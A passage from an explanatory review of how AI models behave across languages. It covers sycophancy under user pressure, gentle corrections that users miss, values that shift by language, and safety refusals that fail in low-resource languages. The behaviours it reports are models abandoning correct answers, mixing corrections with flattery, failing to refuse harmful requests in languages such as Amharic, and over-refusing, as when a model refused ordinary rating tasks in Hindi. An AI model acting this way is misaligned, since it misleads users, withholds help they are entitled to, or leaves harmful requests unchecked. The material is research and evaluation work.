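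Seven extra answers out of 50 are weak evidence for a conclusion about culture. Adapting a question can also make the flattering answer more reasonable. For example, a reply that defers to a parent's wishes might be poor advice in one family and sensible in another. Sattigeri's two annotators initially agreed on which answer was the principled one only about four times in five. Still, if the adaptation caused the extra flattering answers, the translated tests that most researchers use would not detect this effect.

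### Corrections that users may not notice

An assistant can also correct a user so gently that the user misses it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba with seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Qwen 3.5 models. The researchers turned exam questions into 537 false statements and gave the models the same statements in every language. In some requests, the user asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms about it or a professor asked for academic papers on it, and neither asked for a correction.

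The first kind of request shows whether the model can recognise the error, much as the question without pressure does in Pokharel and Agrawal's test. The others show whether it mentions the error unprompted. Models often recognised an error when asked directly but did not point it out when helping the student or professor. In all the languages, they also deferred more when the error came from a textbook than when it came from a friend.

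The models objected in some way in 65.3% of their answers to students and professors. Many of these objections were mild, such as calling a false statement an oversimplification, and 29.4% of all the answers mixed an objection with praise or agreement. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 60.1%.

Four of the seven models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 E4B and both Qwen 3.5 models) called the statement false less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. GPT-5.5 did not, so the pattern does not hold for all recent models. Most objections in those three languages were only indirect. Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi.

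The researchers suggest that the models may be reflecting local manners, since speakers of Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba tend to disagree less directly than speakers of English or German. If so, a Hindi speaker may recognise a hint that an English speaker would miss, and blunter Hindi answers would not necessarily be better. But manners don't explain the praise, because studies of conversation find that Americans give compliments more freely than South and East Asians do.

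In a separate experiment with 300 people, readers sometimes took an answer that contained a correction as neutral or even as agreement. A test that records only whether the model objected would count those answers as successes. The researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash to label the phrases in each answer. Its labels matched those of native speakers less closely in Yoruba than in the other languages, so the Yoruba figures are the least certain.

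Earlier findings conflict even on whether models give in more readily in Hindi or in English. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites a 2025 study by Palnitkar and colleagues in which models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English.

### Agreement with a friend's opinion

Most of these tests use small open models. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, tested three commercial models from 2024, all since replaced. They took 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism from old tweets and asked each model whether it agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The table shows how many opinions each model agreed with.

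| Language | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 160 | 73 | 126 |
| Chinese | 63 | 29 | 151 |
| English | 63 | 11 | 39 |
| French | 62 | 42 | 153 |
| Portuguese | 37 | 20 | 7 |
| Spanish | 87 | 14 | 123 |

GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the opinions in Arabic and 18% in English, and Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 21% and 3%. These large differences may not reflect sycophancy. Each request attributed the opinion to "one of my friends" and asked for the model's own position, so the user never expressed a view for the model to give in to. The test measures agreement, which may vary because a model expresses different values in different languages.

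The pattern of agreement supports that reading. Aldahlawi and colleagues looked for opinions that a model agreed with in one language but in none of the other five. GPT-4o mini had 118 such opinions, 74 of them in Arabic, and Claude had 35, 28 of them in Arabic. The Arabic cases were mainly opinions against feminism and abortion. A model that simply agreed with users would also have agreed with the opposite opinions, which were in the collection too. According to hilaryan's *One Model, Many Personalities*, Anthropic has since described Claude as most deferential in Arabic, a finding that belongs with the question of values.

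The use of GPT-4o to translate the requests adds some doubt. In the example that Aldahlawi and colleagues print, the Spanish version leaves out the question about the model's position. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and its classifications matched those of human readers on all 100 answers they checked. Those answers were only in English and Arabic, so the main Arabic result is fairly safe from grading errors, but the Spanish result is less so.

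### Reasoning before giving way

Pokharel and Agrawal tried four remedies, each of which adds an instruction to the conversation when the user objects. The table shows how much each remedy changed the share of correct TruthfulQA answers that the model abandoned, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model not to change its answer just because someone disagrees | +3.5 | −13.1 | −16.4 |
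| Present the objection as coming from other people | +1.8 | −19.1 | −5.3 |
| Reason step by step | −22.0 | −24.9 | −14.7 |
| Reason in English, then answer | −22.6 | −26.7 | −18.2 |

When reasoning in English, GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 3% of its correct answers, down from 21%. Qwen's rate fell from 35% to 9%, and Llama's from 49% to 26%. Most of the benefit seems to come from reasoning itself rather than from using English, since reasoning in the user's own language worked nearly as well. For GPT-5.4 mini, an instruction to hold firm worked slightly better than step-by-step reasoning.

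Attributing the objection to other people raised Llama's rate by 13.5 points on Global MMLU. The instruction said that others thought the model's answer might be wrong and asked for a final answer without an explanation. This closely resembles one of the original kinds of pressure and also discourages reasoning.

These results are averages over six languages, so they don't show whether the remedies narrow the gaps between languages. Reasoning in English also requires the model to understand the original question, so it might work less well for questions in Yoruba than in Spanish. Pokharel and Agrawal tested no low-resource language. Firmness isn't always good for the user, either. The two reasoning remedies also made models about 23 points less likely to change a wrong answer, even though such changes often led to the right one.

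Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, retrained models instead of adding instructions. In their tests across eleven languages, a simulated user posed as a learner or an expert and suggested a wrong answer, as the parent does with the neighbour's dose. They taught three open models to choose explicitly between asking for clarification, going along with the user and contradicting the user. Each conversation earned a score:

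Score = η × (correct answer) − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (needless contradictions) − γ × (agreement with a misleading user)

The four Greek letters are weights between 0 and 1. A high γ penalizes the model for accepting the user's error on a factual question, while a low γ lets it go along with the user on a matter of taste. During training, the model tried each conversation many times under different weights and learned from the attempts that scored best. It also learned to choose suitable weights for a new request, so nobody has to set them by hand.

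The table shows how often the models followed the wrong suggestion on exam questions, before and after this training.

| Model | English, before | Multilingual, before | English, after | Multilingual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 59% | 12% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 54% | 8% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50% | 59% | 9% | 13% |

Before training, all three models followed the user more often on the multilingual version than on the English one. One of the three was a newer Qwen model than the one that gave way most in English. Unlike Pokharel and Agrawal, Ranaldi and Pucci did not separate sycophancy from ignorance, so weaker knowledge outside English may explain part of the gap. They also selected questions on which a suggestion could sway a model, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary use.

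The models learned mainly from English examples, but the improvement carried over to the other languages. Instructions alone, including an instruction to reason, did not help in the multilingual tests. This conflicts with Pokharel and Agrawal's results, perhaps because users in their tests never suggested a specific wrong answer. When a user does, reasoning may lead the model to find arguments for it.

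Ranaldi and Pucci then added 600 training examples in Italian, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili, and checked whether Llama 3 8B chose the same action for the same request in different languages. The share of requests on which its Swahili and English choices matched rose from 15% to 68%. For Italian and English, it rose from 34% to 88%. Swahili remained the least consistent of the four languages.

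## Does it express the same values in every language?

AI assistants don't express entirely the same values in every language. Anthropic's Claude tends to be warmer in Hindi and more exacting in Russian, even when people ask for similar things. On moral and political questions, leading assistants mostly take the same liberal positions in the major languages researchers have tested, but some rate religion higher and abortion lower when the question is in Arabic. It is still unclear how much of this variation suits the people who speak these languages and how much is an accident of training.

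### How Anthropic measured values

The question of whether to take a new job has no single correct answer, but a reply still favours some things over others, for example by encouraging the person or warning them about a pay cut. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) calls these qualities values and looks for them in 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task. The sample is split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language. The conversations come from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* (2026). Anthropic describes patterns in the replies and does not claim that Claude itself holds the values.

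An earlier Anthropic study found 3,307 values in Claude's replies. The researchers merged similar ones, leaving 339, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each as present or absent in every conversation. Comparing languages on 339 values would be unwieldy, so the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies labelled "warm", for example, are often also "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". A single axis from warmth to rigour can therefore summarise these labels. Anthropic kept four such axes.

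| Axis | Values at each end | Languages at the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement and positive framing, or accuracy and transparency | Warmest in Hindi and Arabic, most rigorous in English and Russian |
| Deference or caution | Accommodation and respect for preferences, or responsible guidance and harm reduction | Most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance and critical thinking, or brevity and compliance | Deepest in English, briefest in Arabic |
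| Candour or execution | Honesty and intellectual humility, or results and optimisation | Most candid in Dutch, most focused on execution in Indonesian |

People also use Claude for different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often and Russian speakers asked for criticism, Claude would look warmer in Hindi even if it treated everyone alike. Anthropic therefore recorded each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed, and statistically removed the differences that these predict. The remaining differences are roughly those between Hindi and Russian replies to similar users with similar requests. However, this adjustment can miss differences that the labels don't capture. For example, two conversations can both count as career advice when one person is choosing a first job and the other has just lost one.

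### Warmth in Hindi and rigour in Russian

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude uses more polite language and humour and more often affirms the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenges assumptions, corrects details and asks for evidence. In a hypothetical example that Anthropic gives but did not test, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker ask what Claude thinks of the same business plan. They may come away with different impressions of how good the plan is because Claude framed its assessment differently.

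Claude defers most to Arabic speakers. This sounds like the sycophancy described in the previous section, but the study did not record whether the user was right. Deference is on one of the two axes that vary least between languages. Claude varies more in how warm it is and how openly it admits uncertainty.

Anthropic gives sizes for the differences between models, but the text of its article only names the languages at the extremes. The largest differences between models are on the axis from deference to caution, where Opus 4.7 is 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 towards deference. If conversations follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. Users have noticed that Opus 4.7 hedges more, so a difference of this size can be visible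 in practice. For the business-plan example, it matters a great deal whether the gap between Hindi and Russian is larger or smaller than this.

The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls. This figure includes variation from all remaining sources, not just language. The other 85% lies outside the axes, so languages could differ in ways that the axes miss. Still, 15% is a lot for four axes. If the 339 values were equally variable and unrelated to each other, any four axes would capture only about 1.2%.

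The labelling is a more serious concern, since Sonnet 4.6 was both the labeller and one of the three models under study. It might label a Hindi courtesy as warmth when a Hindi speaker would consider it ordinary politeness. The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages but could not fully rule out remaining bias. Anthropic also did not measure how the differences affect users, such as whether Hindi speakers trust Claude more or make worse decisions after talking to it.

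### Moral and political opinions

Replies that differ in tone can still recommend the same thing. *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (Piper, 2025) tested opinions more directly. Piper, a journalist, wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and paid human translators to translate them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp answered each question three times in each language, including English.

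Most of the answers were very similar across languages. In all six languages, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her, every model told her it was not her fault and suggested places to get help. When a parent who disapproved of homosexuality asked how to respond to a gay son, ChatGPT recommended listening without judgement in every language. In one exception, DeepSeek helped an English speaker reassure a worried sister about going to a protest, but in Chinese it also discouraged the user from going. ChatGPT gave advice on protesting even in Chinese, so the discouragement seems specific to DeepSeek.

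Finer rating scales reveal more differences between languages. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports scores from two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini) and two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) in four languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Each model rated sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society, 20 times per topic and language. In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Gender equality, democracy and free speech scored about the same in every language. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores.

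The shifts were moderate. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values* reports that a topic's scores typically spread across languages by 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, against 4.2 for each of the two smaller models, though the difference between larger and smaller models could be due to chance. A test like Piper's, where a model only agrees or disagrees, would often miss a shift of that size. Asking a model for a score out of 100 is also odd, and a model that rates abortion lower in Arabic might still give Arabic speakers the same advice about it as it gives others.

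These results suggest that Aldahlawi and colleagues' older findings on Arabic answers about feminism and abortion are partly out of date. The newer models' answers still shift in Arabic on abortion, but hardly at all on gender equality.

### Do the answers match what speakers believe?

If a model's opinions in Arabic came from Arabic speakers, they should resemble what Arabic speakers tell pollsters. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, made this comparison with GPT-4o mini. They used 13 questions from both the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Respondents rate how justifiable an action is from 1 (never) to 10 (always), with actions ranging from dodging a bus fare to abortion and the death penalty. The model answered each question ten times in each survey language.

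The model's answers varied between languages, but the variation did not follow differences in the speakers' own views. Its answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model condemned cheating on taxes and taking bribes almost completely in every language, more strongly than people do. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex clustered in the range typical of Western countries. On political violence, however, its answers differed more between countries than people's answers do.

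One passage of the paper describes the model as more restrictive on homosexuality and abortion than people outside the West, but the discussion implies that it is more permissive. The second is more plausible, since Western publics are more accepting of both and the model's answers are close to theirs.

The method also makes a good match harder for some countries than for others. Vicario and colleagues weighted the model's answers in each language by the share of a country's respondents who took the survey in that language. In Kenya, 86% took it in English and 14% in Swahili, so the model's "Kenyan" answers are mostly its English ones, and a poor match there is weak evidence about its Swahili answers. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Tunisia all share one set of Arabic answers, which can't match all four countries where their survey responses differ.

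*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) varied the user's country instead of the language. It gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 55 World Values Survey questions chosen because countries disagree about them. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least with those of Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28). The United States ranked 14th.

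On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position lay outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a national average reaches 10 only if every respondent answers 10. The many people who choose the end of the scale also fall outside the range of national averages.

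Pourdavood then rewrote the questions as requests for advice and added a sentence to tell Claude which of 12 countries the user was writing from. In three quarters of the comparisons, the position implied by Claude's advice did not change. When it changed, it moved towards the named country's views 60% of the time, only a little more often than away from them. Claude left the matter to the user's own culture or values in 3.5% of its answers.

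Pourdavood suspects that Claude's constitution is partly responsible. The constitution sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends and is central to training, although Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Pourdavood argues that authors from the culture that dominates the training data may reinforce its leanings instead of correcting them. This is possible, but the experiment can't separate the constitution's effect from that of the rest of the training, as Pourdavood acknowledges. Piper found much the same liberal answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which other companies trained without Anthropic's constitution. Sonnet 4 also dates from May 2025, so the results don't test the January 2026 constitution.

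### Adaptation or a failure of training?

The differences between languages may arise partly because Claude adapts to the way people talk. A blunt list of faults that seems helpful in Russian could seem rude in Hindi, and a good human adviser would phrase it differently. hilaryan, who builds multilingual products at a large technology company, argues that holding every language to English standards of rigour would itself be a bias.

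Claude's values may also differ between languages because Anthropic's training worked less well in some of them. Anthropic suggests that teaching Claude to express consistent values could be more effective in languages with plenty of data. If much of the available text in a language is professional writing, Claude may pick up the values of that writing rather than those of ordinary conversation. hilaryan makes a similar point, that text scraped from the web doesn't always reflect a community's real norms.

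These explanations can both be true. Claude could have picked up its warmth in Hindi by accident and still suit Hindi speakers well, or it could reproduce a real habit of politeness so closely that users miss the problem with their plan. Calling a difference a failure also requires a standard to judge it by, and Anthropic says the constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary between languages. Whether they should be uniform is a question of fairness, which can't be settled by measurement.

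Measurements could still narrow down the cause. If Anthropic's training weakens as data runs out, Claude should drift further from its English profile in languages with less text. Some results fit this explanation. Russian has a great deal of web text and sits beside English at the rigorous end, while Hindi and Arabic have much less text. Dutch does not fit, because Claude is more candid in Dutch than in English, which would not happen if it had failed to learn candour outside English. The most informative languages would be those where the amount of text and the speakers' manners would lead us to expect different results, such as Japanese, which has abundant text and a reputation for indirectness. Anthropic has the figures to run this comparison on all 20 languages.

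Comparing companies' models also helps, because a quirk of one company's training should appear only in that company's models, while a norm common in a language's text should affect every company's. The Arabic shift on sex and religion appeared broadly across the GPT and Claude models, which suggests it came from the text. But Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times to rate the topics in Hindi, and *Do frontier LLMs still express different values* found nothing similar for any other combination of model and language. It is hard to think of a Hindi convention that would require such a refusal. Piper found that when asked which qualities children should have, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese, which is evidence against Chinese culture as the explanation for ChatGPT's answer.

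A stricter approach is to predict the differences in advance from facts about the speakers. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, reasoned that people who live with corrupt officials may see an informal payment as a sensible way to get a permit. If their language reflects that experience, a model should rate such payments as more acceptable in Bengali than in Danish. Powdthavee registered the predictions before collecting the data, then had six leading models rate moral dilemmas in nine languages.

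The predictions failed when the dilemmas explicitly named the bribe or the broken institution. This agrees with Vicario and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o mini condemned bribery in every language. Powdthavee suspected that safety training produces a uniform response to such words, so a second study described the situations without them. Answers then varied more across languages than they did for private dilemmas, such as deceiving a friend. The main prediction was that they would also vary more than under the explicit wording, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.086).

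The models' judgements were also only weakly linked to measures of corruption, rule of law and press freedom, with a correlation of 0.16 that could easily be due to chance. Powdthavee reports a clearer link among the eight languages other than Chinese, but decided to exclude Chinese after seeing the data. The models were most lenient in Hindi, even though India does not have the worst corruption score of the group. So far, this is weak evidence that models reflect a community's experiences.

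The language a model reasons in may also matter. Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought through some questions in English before answering in the user's language, which could explain why its opinions varied so little. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) treats the language of the question and the language of the reasoning as separate factors in moral dilemmas. Suppose Claude received the business plan in Hindi and reasoned about it once in Hindi and once in English. If it found fewer faults when reasoning in Hindi, its judgement of the plan would have changed with the language. It might instead find the same faults both times but leave some out of the Hindi reply, in which case the difference would lie in what it chose to tell the user.

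The most useful test for users would be to run Anthropic's example as an experiment. Researchers could plant ten known faults in a business plan, ask for feedback in Hindi and in Russian, and count how many faults each reply mentions. They could then ask Hindi and Russian speakers what was wrong with the plan and whether they would invest in it. If both groups spotted the same faults and made the same decision, the warmth would only be a difference in manners. If the Hindi speakers invested more often, Claude would be giving them worse advice, however natural it sounded. The *Pushback in a Haystack* experiment suggests that this could happen, since its readers sometimes took a gentle correction as agreement. Feedback on the same plan from experienced Hindi-speaking and Russian-speaking advisers would show how much of the difference human professionals think appropriate.

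## Why does safe behaviour learned in English carry over unevenly?

Safety training works best in languages that a model already knows well. Most languages have little raw text and few safety examples, and reward models and safety research favour English. Researchers have documented these shortages well, but they disagree about what goes wrong inside the model. It may fail to recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages, or it may recognise them and still not refuse. Small open models often seem to detect a dangerous topic without understanding the request well enough to distinguish it from a harmless one that sounds similar.

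### Too little text and too few safety examples

English dominates the web text that models learn from, while African languages make up only a tiny share of it. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage of training at which this imbalance turns into a safety gap. They first tested OpenAI's GPT-4, which has long since been replaced. Of its relevant answers to harmful requests, between 25% and 38% were harmful in each of nine low-resource languages, compared with at most 2% in each of nine high-resource ones.

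They then took Llama 2 7B, a Meta model trained only on raw text, and gave it the same safety examples in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The table shows what share of the relevant answers to harmful requests were harmful.

| Training after raw text | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Instruction training on safety examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
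| Preference training with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model gave relevant answers to only 33% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 25% in low-resource ones. Most of those answers were harmful in both groups, so there was hardly any gap between them. Every kind of safety training then helped more in high-resource languages. Shen and colleagues used the same examples for each language in their own training, so a shortage of safety examples can't explain the difference. They attribute it to a shortage of raw text in low-resource languages.

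Their direct test of that explanation is less convincing. They repeated the instruction training on a version of Llama 2 that had read additional multilingual text. Harmful answers fell by 2.4 percentage points in both groups of languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. The extra text may have been too little to matter, or poor machine translation of the safety examples may have caused part of the gap. A shortage of text also can't explain why some commercial models are less safe in English than in Bengali.

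Low-resource languages also lack safety examples outside such experiments. Yong and colleagues note that most safety training data is in English or Chinese. Meta's report on Llama 3 gave safety test results for only eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers have since adapted the model to languages not among those eight, such as Indonesian.

Safety examples in a language may achieve little until the model has been trained on enough general text in that language. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on safety examples in a single low-resource language, harmful answers barely fell in any language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that safety training mainly helps in languages that are well represented in the model's raw training text.

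### Reward models and research

The reward model in Shen and colleagues' preference training picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. Guessing would get 50%. Reward models have improved since. In *CroCo* (2026), two newer models beat the ones that *M-RewardBench* tested in 2024.

Reward models and judge models must do more than pick the better answer, however. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four of each the same requests and answers in 23 languages. Scores were highest in languages such as Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic and lowest in languages such as English, French and Italian. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81, so languages with less web text tended to get higher scores.

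One reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with a single cutoff score for all languages, 23% of English answers passed, compared with 67% of Ukrainian ones. For example, when a user asked why free speech leads to hate speech, an answer that accepted this premise scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed only in Ukrainian.

Generous scores should matter little when training compares several answers to the same request, because all the scores rise together. They matter more when a developer uses one cutoff to select training data, since more bad Ukrainian answers would pass. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators tend to give higher scores when they are less certain, but uncertainty explained only part of the effect. Swahili and Yoruba have far less text available than Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, so the effect could be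 different in those two languages.

Research focuses on English, which makes all these problems harder to notice and fix. In Yong and colleagues' review, the gap between English-only safety papers and the rest was widest in work on alignment methods and on attacks against safeguards, so developers have the least evidence about other languages where they most need it. They also point to an unexplained pattern in earlier studies: training that makes a model less toxic or less biased often carries over well to other languages, but training it to refuse harmful requests does not.

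### Requests that models fail to refuse

Aziz and colleagues tried to explain this by looking inside three open models. They first measured how often each model refused 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The table gives each model's results and shows two of the six low-resource languages separately.

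| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 86.2% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 38.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 22.9% | 4.4% |

The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they usually still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen in Amharic was an exception, refusing 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones.

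The true refusal rates may be somewhat lower, because the judge model, GPT-4o mini, sometimes counted an answer as a refusal when a human reader did not. But an answer that isn't a refusal is not necessarily useful. In Dahir's Somali test, most of the answers that replaced refusals were garbled or off topic.

### The harmfulness score

A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it represents the text as a list of several thousand numbers, known as its activations. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists over many harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, which points from where the model represents harmless requests towards where it represents harmful ones:

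v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is an average list, and dividing by the length of the difference gives the direction a length of 1. The harmfulness score of a request x is how far its own list, h(x), lies along that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Aziz and colleagues computed the direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23. Harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones. If the model represented harm in an entirely different way in Swahili, for example, the score would be useless there. The researchers measured how well the score separated the two kinds of request with the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model refused less than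 a quarter of harmful requests.

But harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful English requests score about 10, harmless ones score about 2, and the model tends to refuse above 7. If harmful Swahili requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, a cutoff of 3 would still separate the two almost perfectly, but the model would refuse few of the harmful ones because most score below 7.

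To test whether low scores cause missing refusals or only correlate with them, Aziz and colleagues raised the scores by adding the direction to the models' activations. The models then refused more harmful requests in many low-resource settings, but they needed a larger increase in these languages than in high-resource ones.

Aziz and colleagues conclude in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. That conclusion is weaker than the title, because a model could still have less of that information in Amharic than in English.

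### A repair with 32 examples

If the score is merely too low, a developer could correct it without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that uses ten directions from high-resource languages instead of one, and adjusted its cutoff for each low-resource language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the method raises the request's score towards the range typical of harmful requests in high-resource languages. It makes a separate adjustment to requests labelled harmless, to limit wrongful refusals.

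Selectivity, the measure used to judge the repair, is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 0. With the repair, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones, for a selectivity of 54.5. Given the same data, the rival methods CAST and AdaSteer scored 33.6 and 6.8.

The unmodified models averaged 34.0, so in this test CAST was no better than doing nothing and AdaSteer was much worse. AdaSteer refused more than half of the harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues adapted both competing methods themselves, and the inventors might have got better results. The table shows the selectivity of each model in the six low-resource languages.

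| Model | Unmodified | Repair using high-resource data only | Repair with 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma gained most of the benefit without any examples in the target language, but Llama became less selective until it was given some. None of the three models lost measurable accuracy on exam questions.

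The harmful requests that the repaired models still failed to refuse show where each model fails. For Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of these requests harmless, so the main problem was recognition. For Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of them harmful, but the model still didn't refuse them after the boost. In Amharic, the classifier caught 84% of harmful requests, but Qwen failed to refuse most of these even with higher scores. A low score is therefore only part of Qwen's problem. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two kinds.

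The repair also worked on requests that people in Indonesia had written or edited. In two forms of Indonesian and three regional languages, Gemma's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 15% to 89%, Qwen's from 6% to 68% and Llama's from 16% to 60%. These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the repair made the models refuse harmless ones too.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

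Aziz and colleagues' harmless requests were ordinary instructions that nobody would mistake for dangerous ones. A score could separate these from requests about bombs based on alarming words alone, regardless of what the user wants. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested this with two sets of requests. The harmless requests in the easy set were like those Aziz and colleagues used. The hard set came from XSTest, where harmless requests, such as the one about killing a Python process, closely resemble harmful ones.

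Researchers trained a classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applied it to nine other languages. The table shows its AUC in six languages, including English.

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B, easy set | Qwen 2.5 7B, hard set | Aya Expanse 8B, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
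| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

On the easy set, the classifier worked almost perfectly in every language, as Aziz and colleagues' results would suggest. On the hard set, it remained excellent in English and French but did little better than guessing in Amharic. The easy set was also partly solvable from the length of the requests, which alone gave an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 on the hard set.

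Translation may account for some of the drop. A small translation model produced all the non-English requests, and many XSTest questions depend on a double meaning. If a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a snake in Amharic, the classifier loses the clue that the original was harmless. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally well, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese, which makes bad translation less likely as the main cause. However, this check can miss a lost double meaning, because a word-for-word translation can still turn back into perfect English.

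Tokenizers may also contribute. Qwen's splits Telugu into about eight tokens for every English word, which could spread the meaning across too many tokens for the model to combine. Languages with more splitting tended to have larger drops, and once Balani and Panda controlled for splitting, the link with the amount of training text was no longer statistically significant. But Qwen's tokenizer splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic, and the drop in Hindi was far smaller. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of splitting from that of the amount of training text.

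Balani and Panda's results limit how well Aziz and colleagues' repair can be expected to work. An AUC of 0.79 in Swahili is still a useful signal, and even a weak one can be enough to restore many refusals. But the wrongful refusal rate of 12.7% was measured on ordinary instructions. Wrongful refusals might be much more common when, for example, a parent asks in Amharic how much of a medicine would be dangerous for a child, because the repair would have to distinguish that question from one asked by someone planning a poisoning.

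### How much of the English signal remains?

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* seems to contradict Aziz and colleagues more directly. It covers four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each question, adapted to how people in their community would put it.

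The researchers computed how a model's activations shift between safe and harmful requests in English, and did the same in each African language. The retained component measures how much of the English shift is also present in the other language:

Retained component = (English shift · other shift) / (English shift · English shift) × 100%

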